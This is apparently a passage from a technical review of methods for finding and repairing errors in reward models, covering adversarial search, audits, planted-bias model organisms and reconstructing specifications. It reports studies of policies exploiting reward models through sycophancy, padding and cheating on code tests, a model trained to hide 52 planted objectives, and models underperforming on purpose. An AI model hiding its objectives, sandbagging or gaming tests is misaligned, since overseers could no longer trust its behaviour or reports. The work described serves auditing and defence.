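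To find good answers with low scores, the method uses a policy aligned with the preference data. At each step, this policy proposes its k most likely next tokens (words or parts of words), and the method chooses the token that minimises

R-hat(answer so far) − α · log(probability of the token)

The second term keeps the search from lowering the score with nonsense text. Suppose one token has a probability of 30% and would bring the score to 0.2, while another has a probability of 1% and would bring it to −0.1. With α = 0.1, the values are about 0.32 and 0.36, so the search picks the likelier token. With α = 0.05, they are about 0.26 and 0.13, so it picks the unlikely one.

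The method looks for bad answers with high scores by starting from a policy trained on reversed preferences and maximising the score plus the probability term. In both directions, R-hat must score unfinished answers, although it was trained on complete ones. The researchers accept that this is theoretically imperfect but cite earlier work in which it worked well enough in practice.

REFORM runs this search on the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss. Earlier work by Pathmanathan and others suggests that these pairs influence training the most. REFORM keeps only the new answers that R-hat scores wrongly, pairs each with the original answer it should rank above or below, and trains a new reward model on the old and new data together.

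Pathmanathan and Huang tested the method on two datasets about helpful and harmless answers, with 42,537 and 75,077 training pairs. The reward models used Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B. The search found failures among both good and bad answers, whereas random edits and prompts based on known attributes mostly found failures among the bad ones. With Qwen, the search produced examples that exploited the model's handling of several languages, without being instructed to do so.

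The researchers then altered test answers by padding them, or by capitalising, repeating or misspelling harmful words. They report that REFORM made the reward models 35–45% more robust on average, though it did slightly worse on capitalisation. On unaltered pairs, the Mistral reward model's accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other, net losses of only 3 and 9 pairs out of 512 in each. But both models still failed to match about a third of the ordinary labels, so REFORM made them more consistent under these alterations without making them more accurate overall.

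Policies trained on the repaired Mistral reward model produced answers about as readable as before. Gemini, a Google language model, rated them slightly less harmful.

REFORM retrains on new answers that no person has labelled. It assumes that an answer is good if the aligned policy helped write it, and bad if the policy trained on reversed preferences did. If the original data favour confident errors, the aligned policy is likely to favour them too, and the method could add them to the training data as good answers. The researchers suggest having people label the new answers, which would help if those people did not share the bias.

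The search can also miss an error even when the labels are right. In one reference pair from the confident-answer example, R-hat gives 1.5 to the accurate, confident answer and 0 to the inaccurate, hesitant one. Making the accurate answer hesitant lowers its score to 1.0, still above 0, and making the inaccurate answer confident raises its score to 0.5, still below 1.5. Neither change counts as a failure, so REFORM would add nothing to the training data and the bonus for confidence would remain.

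The bonus reverses a ranking only when the difference in accuracy is small, such as between a confident, wrong answer and a hesitant one that is partly right. The search might produce both, but the method compares each new answer only with an original one. It could easily be extended to compare new answers with each other.

Some errors may also lie far from the 5% of pairs where the search begins. In *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, an earlier version of the work, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) say that generating every possible failure could be intractable, and they do not claim universal robustness. They also note that the method finds examples of failures but not the reasons for them.

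### Labelling cases where the policy and the reward disagree

Developers with a limited labelling budget have to decide which answers people should check. *Targeting Misalignment* (Liu, Khajavi and colleagues, 2025) selects the cases where a strong starting policy and the reward model disagree. When the reward model gives a high score to an answer the policy rarely gives, the score might be a useful correction to the policy or an error in the reward model, and a person can find out which.

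For each prompt, the method samples several answers from the policy and measures how unusual each answer's score and log probability are within that group:

conflict = | (score − average score) / spread of scores − (log probability − average log probability) / spread of log probabilities |

The spread is the standard deviation. Suppose four answers have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. If their log probabilities are −16, −14, −12 and −10, the policy and the reward model agree perfectly and every conflict is zero. If the log probabilities are in the reverse order, the conflicts are about 2.7, 0.9, 0.9 and 2.7. The method also counts how many pairs of answers the policy and the reward model rank in the same order. It selects prompts with low agreement and a high average conflict. Longer answers usually have lower log probabilities, so some of these conflicts may reflect length rather than content.

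In the safety experiment, the policy had learned 7 categories of harm and a smaller reward model had learned 8, with one in common. In the helpfulness experiment, the policy learned to write helpful answers and the reward model learned to score them, each from a different 30% of the same dataset, with a 10% overlap in prompts. Stronger reward models or GPT-4o, rather than people, supplied the extra labels. The table gives the trained policies' average scores from a separate grading model, using GPT-4o's labels and the conflict threshold that worked best in each experiment.

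| Extra labels | Safety (lower is better) | Helpfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.92 | −2.32 |
| Randomly chosen answers | −1.46 | 1.06 |
| The same number of answers with high conflict | −3.53 | 3.31 |

Choosing answers by conflict clearly beat choosing them at random. Liu and colleagues also found that raising the conflict threshold improved alignment even though fewer answers qualified, and took this as evidence that strong conflicts identify the most important errors. But random selection also worked best with the fewest labels, so something other than conflict strength must explain part of the improvement.

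The method does not send cases to people when the policy and the reward model agree. Liu and colleagues consider these cases low-risk because they assume that the starting policy is strong. That assumption is dangerous for restoration, because the policy and the reward model may have learned the same bias from similar data.

In one of their examples, the method may have caught a harmful answer by luck. A user asked how to conceal the disposal of toxic chemicals, and the policy produced instructions. Neither model had learned about environmental harm, and the reward model gave the answer a high score. The method flagged the answer only because the policy had given it a low probability, which the researchers say may have been for unrelated reasons. If the policy had given it a high probability, the two models would have agreed and the method would not have flagged it.

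Training can also remove the conflict that would have revealed an error. Before training, the reference policy cites invented sources in 0.1% of its answers, but R-hat scores these answers highly. With eight answers per prompt, about 0.8% of prompts would include at least one such answer, so a search over 10,000 prompts would probably find about 80 conflicts. After training at β = 0.1, 96% of answers have invented sources, and these no longer register as conflicts because the policy now favors the answers that R-hat scores highly. When the method runs for several rounds, it replaces the starting policy with the newly trained one, so an error that survives one round may be harder to find in the next. Developers could avoid this by always measuring conflict against a policy that never trained on R-hat.

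### When the trusted labels share the error

Labellers can make mistakes by accident or because they share the reward model's bias. Developers can correct the accidental mistakes. If labellers accidentally mislabel 1% of cases, 30,000 checks of a perfect reward model will produce about 300 disagreements, and rechecking those 300 will resolve most of them.

A shared bias produces no disagreement to look at. Suppose labellers fail to notice a share s of the reward model's errors, because they make the same mistakes. If n checks find no disagreement, the upper bound on the true error rate becomes

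upper bound ≈ 3 / (n · (1 − s))

If labellers miss 90% of the errors, developers need ten times as many checks for the same assurance, and if labellers miss every error, no number of checks is enough. The same applies when labellers see too little of what a system did, as with the hidden installation errors described earlier.

Developers can estimate s by planting errors among the cases. They could take questions whose answers they have verified independently, write a confident, wrong answer to each, and count how often the labellers accept it. If labellers accept 60% of the planted errors, s is 0.6 for errors of that type, and 30,000 clean checks rule out an error rate of 1 in 4,000 rather than 1 in 10,000. If telling labellers to verify each claim before judging lowers that share to 10%, the same number of checks rules out a rate of about 1 in 9,000.

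Reference cases that separate accuracy from tone also help, but only if the labellers can check accuracy without relying on tone, for example by running the code or looking up the source.

Developers can plant errors or separate features only to target biases they have thought of. Even then, correct labels may not remove a hidden preference if the training cases never trigger it.

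## What can audits find?

An audit is a search for preferences that developers have not thought of. Auditors can examine the reward model itself or a policy trained on it, and they learn different things from each.

Auditors who have the reward model can write any answer they like and read its score. In the confident-answer example, scoring the same answer in a confident and a hesitant tone exposes the bonus without human labels, although the hard part is thinking to vary the tone.

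An auditor can get that idea from a policy, because training has already moved the policy towards whatever R-hat scores highly. But the policy's other training data also shapes its behaviour, so it may barely show a preference that R-hat has. After training at β = 0.5 in the earlier example, only 0.7% of answers had invented sources, so an auditor who read 100 answers would have about an even chance of seeing none.

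### Which features raise the score

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, measured how much particular features of a text add to its reward. They used Anthropic's public dataset of 160,800 pairs of conversations, in which people had chosen the more helpful or less harmful one. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each conversation for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were the intended targets of training. The other 17 included eloquence and a positive tone. The researchers then fitted

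score = baseline for the pair + sum of β_k over the features the text has + error

Each β_k estimates how many points feature k adds when the other features stay the same.

They fitted this to two versions of a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant, one from before training on this dataset and one from after. The earlier version scored harmless text 0.85 points lower than harmful text, and the later version scored it 2.09 points higher. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81 points. Developers who suspect an update could make the same comparison without knowing which preference changed, provided that preference is on their list of features.

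The features also have to vary separately. SEAL drops a feature if the others predict more than 80% of its variation. On the reference data in the confident-answer example, it would drop either tone or accuracy and attribute all 1.5 points to the other. Once auditors add answers in which tone and accuracy vary separately, the regression correctly attributes 1 point to accuracy and 0.5 to tone.

The later version still scored the rejected text higher in 26% of all pairs, which Revel and colleagues call alignment resistance. In 8% of all pairs, the earlier version agreed with the human choice but the later one did not. These figures alone don't prove a fault, because even a perfect reward model would disagree with some noisy human choices.

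The disagreements were more common where GPT-4 Turbo also disagreed with the people. Among the pairs where it had a preference, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the people in 86% of those where both versions of the reward model had done so, but in only 34% of those where neither had. It found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of all pairs. Many of the human choices may therefore have been close to arbitrary.

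A second test gives more direct evidence of an unwanted preference. The researchers had a language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different style while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. When the rewriting made the preferred text less positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to the wrong text rose by 13%.

Some reward models come with labelled features. ArmoRM produces 19 scores, with names such as helpfulness, safety and verbosity, and combines them into one reward. An informal, unreviewed analysis of 1,600 answers suggests that these names are an unreliable guide to what the scores measure. The helpfulness and correctness scores had a rank correlation of 0.94, and the safety and honesty scores 0.86. A developer who gave more weight to one score in either pair would in practice also reward the other.

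The same analysis checked whether each score was higher for the answer that people preferred. The verbosity score was higher for the preferred answer in only 39% of pairs from the Anthropic dataset. This doesn't show that the score is faulty, since people may have preferred shorter answers. On pairs chosen to differ mainly in verbosity, it was higher for the wordier answer 95% of the time. On pairs chosen to differ mainly in helpfulness, the helpfulness score was higher for the more helpful answer only 67% of the time, compared with 71% for the safety score.

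### Training a model to exploit the reward

Both of these analyses need a list of features. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead use a two-stage method that trains a policy to find the reward model's weaknesses.

In the first stage, a policy called the Hacker trains against a fixed reward model. A small network called the Auditor reads the reward model's internal representation of each answer, just before the final step that turns it into a score. The Auditor estimates the probability A that the answer is genuinely good. The Hacker maximises

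R-hat + λ · log A − a KL penalty

so it gains most from answers that score highly and that the Auditor rates as genuine.

The Auditor learns from examples of both kinds. The genuine examples are preferred answers from the original data, which the researchers checked against a separate measure of quality for each task. The exploitative examples are Hacker answers with a high value of

(1 − C) · G

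G is the amount by which the Hacker's answer outscores the preferred answer, divided by the score gap between the preferred and rejected answers. It is zero if the Hacker's answer scores lower than the preferred answer. C compares two directions in the reward model's internal representation, one from the rejected answer to the preferred answer and the other from the rejected answer to the Hacker's. It is 1 if the two directions are the same.

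Suppose the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred answer 2 and the Hacker's answer 3.5, so G is 1.5. If C is 0.9, the product G(1 − C) is 0.15, and the Hacker's answer looks like a better version of what people wanted. If C is 0.2, the product is 1.2, and the high score seems to come from something else.

In the second stage, the researchers freeze the Auditor and train a new policy on

gated reward = R-hat · A^γ

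In a test on answers with similarly high rewards, the average A was 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploitative ones. With γ = 2, a reward of 0.9 would fall to 0.71 if A were 0.89 and to 0.04 if A were 0.21.

The researchers tried the method on sycophancy, needlessly long answers and code that cheats its tests. These results are for Llama 3.1 8B.

| | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | Gated reward |
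|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Average length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Rate of cheating on code tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Success on held-out code tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

Gating removed most of the bad behaviour that ordinary training had added, with little or no loss of usefulness. It also did better than retraining the reward model on the same Hacker answers. The Auditor was less reliable on kinds of exploitation it had not trained on. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, an Auditor trained on either sycophancy or length scored about 0.76 on the other. Auditors trained on either of these and tested on code, or the reverse, scored only 0.55 to 0.62.

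Like quantilisation, the method leaves R-hat's errors in place. The formula also assumes positive scores. If an exploitative answer scores −2 and its A is 0.21, gating raises its reward to about −0.09. Developers would therefore have to choose the zero point of the scores carefully.

The first stage could also miss the confidence bonus, for the same reason as REFORM. A wrong, confident answer still scores below the preferred answer in every reference pair, so G is zero and the method would not use it as an example of exploitation.

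### A game with 52 invented biases

In the best-known test of policy audits, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models score highly, for instance that they give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, and to conceal this. They then asked teams of auditors to work out what the model was doing. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) report in *Diff Mining* that some teams failed even after tens of hours of work.

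Kocher and colleagues also describe a game in which auditors had to find the two models in a group of five that were deliberately underperforming. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly. The test is useful because the auditors could also raise false alarms about the three models that weren't underperforming on purpose.

In the game with 52 biases, no real reward model had those biases. The auditors were looking for what a policy had learned about an imaginary reward model, so their successes don't show that an audit can recover a real one's preferences. With a real reward model, though, auditors could check a suspicion directly. If a policy kept adding chocolate to recipes, they could use the reward model to score the same recipes with and without chocolate. If the scores did not change, the habit probably came from somewhere else, such as the fine-tuning data.

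Researchers have since built an open copy of the game's model from Llama 3.3 70B and tried newer methods on it.

### Comparing a model with its original version

Diff Mining looks for traces of training in a model's predictions on ordinary text. Kocher and colleagues give the trained model and its original version the same passages from the web. At each position, they compare the two models' logits, the scores a model gives every possible next token before converting those scores into probabilities. A model trained on documents about baking may give "cake" a slightly higher logit even in a passage about something else.

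The method lists the 100 tokens whose logits increased most at each position, then counts how many lists each token appears on. The suggested settings of 1,000 passages with 30 positions each produce 30,000 lists. If the increases were random and the vocabulary had 100,000 tokens, each token would appear on about 30 lists, so a token on thousands of lists stands out.

On the game's model, the top tokens pointed to at least a third of the 52 biases. "Kotlin", a programming language, ranked fifth and "chocolate" eighth. Several names of chemical elements matched a supposed preference for quoting atomic numbers. The results also depended on the choice of text. Spanish or multilingual passages brought up colour words, which matched a supposed preference for such words in Spanish answers.

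These matches are much easier to make if you already have the list of biases. Kocher and colleagues match the token "math" to a preference for reassuring users that maths can be difficult, which no auditor could guess from that one word. They match "Kotlin" to a penalty for a particular feature of Kotlin code, but the token alone doesn't show whether Kotlin is something to seek or avoid. The researchers recommend the method as a first step in an audit, which seems appropriate.

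Diff Mining needs the original model as well as the changed one, but not the internal workings of either. It can't be applied directly to a reward model, which produces a single score instead of logits for the next token. But developers who have kept an earlier version could adapt the idea by scoring a large collection of answers with both versions and looking for words that are unusually common in the answers whose scores rose most.

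### Training a model to review its own answers

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) add to the model a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can switch on and off. The model first answers a question with the adapter off, so the adapter cannot influence the answer. The researchers then switch the adapter on and prompt the model to review what it has just done and end with a verdict of pass or fail.

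If the training reviews contained only what an outside reader could see, the adapter would learn to imitate one. The researchers therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write each task with two sets of instructions, one neutral and one designed to cause misbehaviour. For a task about reviewing an essay, the second set might tell the model to avoid upsetting the user. Claude then wrote the reviews knowing which instructions had led to which answer. None of these training examples contained the game's 52 biases.

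In the test, half the answers exploited one of the biases and half did not.

| Reviewer | Exploitative answers flagged | Other answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| The game's model, without the adapter | 0% | 100% |
| An ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The game's model, with the adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% |

Overall accuracy with the adapter was 96.0%, and it was the same for a version trained without any topics related to reward hacking. Many of the written reviews named the specific bias, which a reader could not have worked out from the answer.

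These figures are somewhat favourable because the researchers tried two to four review prompts for each version and reported the best. Bad answers would also be much rarer in a real audit. If 1% of 10,000 answers exploited a bias, the method would flag about 97 of those 100 answers but also about 465 of the other 9,900, so only 17% of the flagged answers would actually exploit the bias.

The method can reveal only what the model already represents about its own behaviour, which is a more serious limit for restoration. The game's model had learned explicit claims about reward models, and the reviews repeated them. A policy that drifted towards a confident tone because such answers scored well may have no comparable claim for the reviews to repeat. Dietz and colleagues found that the reviews were very poor at identifying made-up statistics unless the training covered them, perhaps because the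 model does not represent an invented number as false.

### Amplifying a faint preference

Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Detect*, studied preferences that appear only when the relevant subject comes up. They gave a small Llama model a preference for owls or the soft drink Fanta by training it, only on prompts about other subjects, to imitate a copy of itself that had been instructed to favour one of them. They then picked a stage of training at which the model expressed the preference if asked but almost never mentioned it otherwise.

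An auditor who doesn't think to ask about animals or drinks can easily miss such a preference. The method makes it appear across a wider range of prompts. It keeps the original model's weights fixed and adds a cartridge, a short block of learned values that acts like an invisible prompt. Training on 5,000 ordinary prompts adjusts the cartridge until the original model, with the cartridge added, matches the suspect model's output probabilities as closely as possible. The cartridge is too small to reproduce every difference between the two models, so it mainly captures the one most consistent across prompts.

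Suppose that on an unrelated prompt the planted preference raises the logit for "owl" by 2.0, while many small, scattered changes lower it by 1.8, for a net increase of 0.2. If the cartridge reproduces the preference's full effect but only a tenth of the scattered changes' effect, the net increase becomes 1.82, and the model may start talking about owls unprompted.

The researchers then used Petri, an automated auditor that questions a model over several turns. They told it to look for unjustified preferences without saying which ones. The table shows the share of sessions in which Petri found the preference, before amplification and with three ways of copying the suspect model's behaviour.

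| Planted preference | Suspect model | Cartridge | LoRA adapter | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owls, Llama | 37% | 70% | 10% | 17% |
| Fanta, Llama | 33% | 100% | 47% | 47% |
| Owls, Qwen | 12% | 40% | 7% | 23% |
| Fanta, Qwen | 8% | 47% | 7% | 3% |

The larger copies also learned the preference, but they had enough capacity to reproduce the changes that concealed it. The cartridge also worked after the kind of further training developers usually do. The researchers took a model that preferred owls and trained it on school maths until its accuracy rose from 68.5% to 78.5%. With the cartridge, Petri still found the preference in 93% of sessions (28 of 30), compared with about 27% for the other two copies.

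A 16-token cartridge was more effective than shorter or longer ones. Talaei and colleagues suggest trying several lengths and reporting the strongest result. This gives an auditor more chances to raise a false alarm, so developers should run the same search on a model they know to be clean.

It is uncertain how well the method would work on a preference learned from a reward model. The researchers planted their biases with a prompt, and they think the cartridge works well partly because it acts on the model the same way a prompt does. They expect weaker results for biases with a more complex structure, such as political framing.

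### How realistic are planted biases?

Planting a bias lets researchers know whether an audit succeeded, but how they plant it can affect the result. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained 80 existing test models, each with a hidden rule for a decision such as whether to buy a car. The original models had learned by imitating example answers and had lost some of their general conversational ability. Retraining with direct preference optimization (DPO) preserved more of that ability. Where it improved most, the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's internal states into words, also tended to become better at revealing the rule.

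The researchers then planted three biases in models that answer medical questions. Some models diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis too readily in women, some treated young patients too aggressively, and others gave Asian patients low doses. An automated auditor examined 163 of these models and found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily. It did much better when a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning (correlation 0.79).

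More realistic test models were not consistently easier or harder to audit. Among models with the racial bias, those with better medical accuracy had more bias-related words in their internal states (a correlation of 0.49), while among models with the gender bias, those that were better at conversation had fewer (−0.40). Results from planted biases could therefore overstate or understate how well an audit would do on a natural error. The researchers do not claim that realism caused these differences.

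Even a well-built test model has a bias that somebody chose and can describe in a sentence. Some testers who sensed that something was wrong with GPT-4o did not describe its flattery so clearly. An accidental bias may also come from a small part of a large training run. Kocher and colleagues partly addressed this by mixing in up to twice as much ordinary text as biased text, and Diff Mining still found more relevant tokens than the earlier method they compared it with.

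SEAL's findings avoid this problem because nobody planted the bonus for eloquence. But the researchers also had no list of known flaws to check their findings against, so they had to decide for themselves which preferences were unwanted.

### When is a preference an error?

An audit of R-hat can show that a confident tone adds half a point, but whether that is a fault depends on the specification.

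| Finding | A specification that makes it an error | A specification that allows it |
|---|---|---|
| A confident tone adds 0.5 points | Prefer accurate answers whatever their tone | Prefer answers that commit to a conclusion |
| Eloquent text scores 0.81 points higher | Judge only helpfulness and harmlessness | Reward good writing as well |
| Recipes with chocolate score higher | Give users the recipe they asked for | Promote a chocolate maker's products |

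In the auditing game, the organisers knew that the preference for chocolate was an error because they had invented it. Developers who find a preference in their own reward model have no list of known errors to check it against.

Whether the disagreements in SEAL are errors by the reward model depends on the specification. When both versions of the reward model disagreed with the human choice on a pair and GPT-4 Turbo had a preference, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the reward model about two-thirds of the time. If the specification consists of the human labels, the reward model is wrong on all these pairs. If it is a document that requires helpful and harmless answers, some of the labels may be mistakes, and training the reward model to match those mistakes would create a new divergence.

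An intended preference can also be too strong or too weak. In SEAL, harmlessness was worth 2.09 points, so a harmful answer with three attractive features worth 0.8 points each would outscore a harmless answer without them. This would be an error if the specification says harmlessness comes first, but a specification that only lists harmlessness among several aims doesn't settle whether it is one.

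Comparing two versions of a reward model shows what changed, but developers may have made the change on purpose. To tell a fault from a deliberate revision, they need to know what the specification required at the time. If nobody kept a copy of the specification, they have to work that out from whatever labels, models and behaviour remain.

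## Can the earlier specification be recovered from what remains?

How much of the earlier specification developers can recover depends on what has survived. A written specification only needs interpreting, but if all they have is preference labels, an old reward function or a trained policy, they must infer the specification from that evidence. Each inference requires an assumption about how the specification produced the evidence.

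### When the document survives

Someone still has to turn a written specification into verdicts on particular answers. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) divides this kind of work into three roles. A discoverer proposes principles, an annotator decides whether each principle applies and which of two answers it favours, and an executor combines these votes into a final choice. Developers who still have the specification need only the annotator and the executor.

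Suppose the document asks for accurate, brief and polite answers. Answer A is more accurate, while answer B is shorter and more polite. B is better on two of the three principles, but A is better if accuracy comes first. Unless the document ranks its principles, either choice is consistent with it.

Clifford and colleagues had six language models apply the same 60 principles to pairs of answers from three preference datasets.

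| | Same model, run again | Two different models |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on whether a principle applied | 87.0% | 82.8% |
| Agreed on which answer it favoured, if both applied it | 80.5% | 72.2% |

Some of this disagreement is random. Suppose each model has a usual verdict on every case and departs from it 11% of the time. Two runs of the same model would then agree about 80% of the time, and two models would agree 72% of the time if their usual verdicts differed on about 14% of cases. Developers who checked a perfect reward model against a new AI judge could therefore find many disagreements caused only by the change of judge.

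The verdict also depends on which model applies the principles and how. A language model that read the whole list and gave a verdict agreed with a simple majority of the votes only 73.4% of the time. Discarding weak principles and rewriting others using cases where they had failed raised this agreement to 78.4%, but two models still agreed on which answer a principle favoured only 73.0% of the time.

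These principles were one-line rules, such as a preference for bullet points, that language models had extracted from data. A developer's specification is usually longer and may include examples and an order of priority, so it could settle more cases, but the study did not test such documents. Developers should still keep a record of the model and instructions they used to apply the specification, because the text alone may not reproduce the old verdicts.

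### When only the labels survive

In Constitutional AI, a language model judges answers by a written list of principles, called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, work backwards from the judgments to the list. They look for a constitution of at most n principles that maximises

agreement(original labels, labels a language model gives when it follows the constitution)

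Their method has five steps:

1. Show a language model a pair of answers and the recorded choice, and ask for principles that could explain the choice. Repeat this for many pairs.
2. Group principles with similar meanings.
3. Keep one principle from each group, chosen at random.
4. Have a language model apply each remaining principle to the pairs, and compare its votes with the recorded choices.
5. Discard principles that don't help or that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs. Rank the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes, and keep the top n.

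Suppose there are 200 pairs. "Prefer the more accurate answer" applies to 120 of them and is right on 84 and wrong on 36, so it scores 48. "Reject instructions for making weapons" is right on all four pairs it applies to, but the method discards it because four pairs are 2% of the data, below the 10% threshold. The threshold removes principles that fit only a few odd cases, but it could also remove the most important rule in a specification. Developers trying to recover a specification should look at the rare principles separately.

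A language model may reproduce human choices because its default judgments already match theirs. To rule this out, Findeis and colleagues reversed the labels in AlpacaEval, a dataset of human preferences, so that the answers most people disliked counted as preferred. Without a constitution, GPT-4o's choices matched 27% of the reversed labels. With a constitution extracted from 65 pairs, they matched 66% of the labels on 65 new pairs. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions, so the result depended heavily on which model applied the principles.

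Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, found that the original method often produced principles that were too specific. Under one principle, the judge had to favour the response that engaged with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. In their first version, they asked the model for more general principles and kept the principle nearest the centre of each group instead of a random one. In their second, they also grouped pairs by how the two answers differed in content, style or sentiment, then showed the model three similar pairs at once. The table gives the share of choices in new pairs that each constitution reproduced, and includes an irrelevant constitution with principles such as "prefer cats over dogs".

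| Data | Irrelevant constitution | Original method | First improvement | Second improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rewritten to follow five known principles | 62.5% | 92.0% | 94.0% | 93.0% |
| Pairs with clearly different quality ratings | 46.95% | 71.2% | 73.8% | 76.2% |
| Ordinary pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data | 56.6% | 60.65% | 60.55% | 60.75% |

The methods worked well when the data followed a few simple principles or the answers differed clearly in quality, but on the ordinary harmlessness data, the best constitution did only about four percentage points better than the irrelevant one. Including numerical ratings when generating principles raised the first improvement's accuracy on the rated pairs from 73.8% to 76.8%, so ratings are worth using along with the choices if developers still have them.

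In the first dataset, Henneking and Beger could also compare each recovered constitution with the true one. A language model rated their similarity at 5.0 out of 10 for the original method and 5.4 for the second improvement. But the true constitution scored only 5.8 when compared with itself, so these ratings are a rough guide at best.

Without the true constitution, developers have to judge a recovered one by how well it reproduces the labels, and very different lists of principles can do equally well. Clifford and colleagues had DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o-mini each extract principles from the same PRISM data. DeepSeek's list included expressing understanding of the user's concern and staying true to a character's traits, while GPT-4o-mini's included inviting further elaboration and giving advice about cash flow. DeepSeek's list reproduced 65.7% of new choices and GPT-4o-mini's reproduced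 66.0%.

Reconstruction accuracy also varied with the executor. These averages cover six models and three datasets.

| How the votes became a choice | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| A language model read the whole list | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| The most accurate applicable principle decided | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| A decision tree learned from the votes | 58.0% | 62.3% |

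A language model can fill gaps in a vague list with its own preferences. This may raise accuracy, but it leaves part of the standard unwritten. After refinement, majority voting was nearly as accurate as the language model, and anyone can check how it reached a verdict, so it seems the better choice for restoration. The decision tree's poor results may come from its form, since a tree needs at least 32,768 end points to reproduce a majority vote among 31 principles.

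Accuracy also varied by model, from 60.2% with GPT-5.4-nano to 68.0% with DeepSeek v3.1 on AlpacaEval when one model did all the work. The test had only 128 pairs, so some of this range is probably chance.

In the confident-answer example, none of these methods can separate accuracy from tone using the reference pairs. A language model might well produce "prefer accurate answers" because that seems a more sensible rule than "prefer confident answers", but the choice would come from the language model rather than from the pairs.

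The testing step is more useful on labels where tone and accuracy vary separately. Findeis and colleagues tested the principle of choosing the answer that "presents a definitive stance without nuance" on users' preferences from Chatbot Arena and on PRISM. Where the principle applied, it matched people's choices in 57.1% of cases in Chatbot Arena but only 49.1% in PRISM. The researchers note that a match does not prove that people chose an answer for that reason.

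### When an old reward function survives

A surviving reward function gives developers a score for every case, but its designer may have thought about only a few of them. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats such a reward as evidence of what its designer wanted. In the paper's example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward that works well on the maps she has in mind, none of which contain lava. When the robot later encounters lava, the reward gives it no reason to avoid it.

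The method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they were designing for. Let w be the true value of each feature, such as a square of dirt or grass, and let φ be the average number of each feature the robot encounters there when it follows the written reward. Then w · φ is the true value of that behaviour. By Bayes' rule,

P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) · e^(b · w · φ) / Z(w)

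P(w) is how plausible w seemed beforehand, and b is the designer's assumed skill at choosing rewards. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. Dividing by it prevents a w from gaining an advantage by making every behaviour look good.

The designer's maps contained no lava, so the lava count in φ would be zero whatever reward she wrote. The value of lava therefore cancels out of the formula, and the written reward provides no evidence about it. This is a case of the partial identifiability described earlier.

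Suppose reaching the target is worth 10 points and each step subtracts 1. A short route takes four steps and crosses one square of lava, while a long route takes seven steps and avoids lava. Crossing a square of lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10 points.

| Value of lava | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −4 | 3 |
| 0, as in the written reward | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 16 | 3 |
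| Average | 6 | 3 |
| Worst case | −4 | 3 |

Averaging over the possible rewards still sends the robot through the lava, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use risk-averse planning, which chooses the route with the best worst case. The robot then takes the longer route around the lava. It would also avoid an unfamiliar square that contained a pot of gold, a drawback the researchers acknowledge.

Unlike policy training, risk-averse planning compares scores across different rewards, so the rewards need a common zero point. The best results came from setting the score of the average behaviour on the original maps to zero. Taking the worst case separately at each step also helped, because the planner tests only a sample of possible rewards. When it takes the worst case for a whole route, a single sampled reward has to capture the danger of every kind of terrain at once.

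In simulated grid worlds, this approach usually avoided lava, even when the robot had raw sensor readings but no lava detector. It did worse when the designer based her reward on a classifier that labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. This problem was harder because the method had to find a simple reward that matched behaviour planned from those labels and also estimate how uncertain that reward was.

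In another experiment, which closely resembles the confident-answer example, two sensors always agreed during design but later disagreed about a new kind of square. The written reward relied on one sensor, though a reward based on the other would have worked equally well on the original maps. Risk-averse planning sent the robot to a target that both sensors recognised.

Applying this method to an old reward model is an inference. Suppose the surviving reward is a + 0.5c, and its designers tested it only on the reference pairs. The rewards 1.5a and 1.5c would have produced the same behaviour there, so the test cannot distinguish the three. For the new prompt, the worst possible score is 0 for both the confident, wrong answer and the hesitant, partly right one. The method correctly shows that the old reward cannot settle the choice, so developers would have to ask someone.

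According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), developers making this inference must know the reward, the other rewards the designer could have chosen, and how the agent would behave under each. So they should keep the test cases alongside the reward.

If several old rewards survive, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) offers a way to combine them. It treats each reward, designed for a particular environment, as separate evidence about the same goal. A reward tested on answers with varied tones could provide information that a reward tested only on the reference pairs lacks. But the method assumes that designers chose the rewards independently. Successive versions of a reward model often share data or start from the same model, so the method could treat five versions with the same bias as five independent pieces of evidence that the bias is part of the goal.

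### When the designer misunderstood the environment

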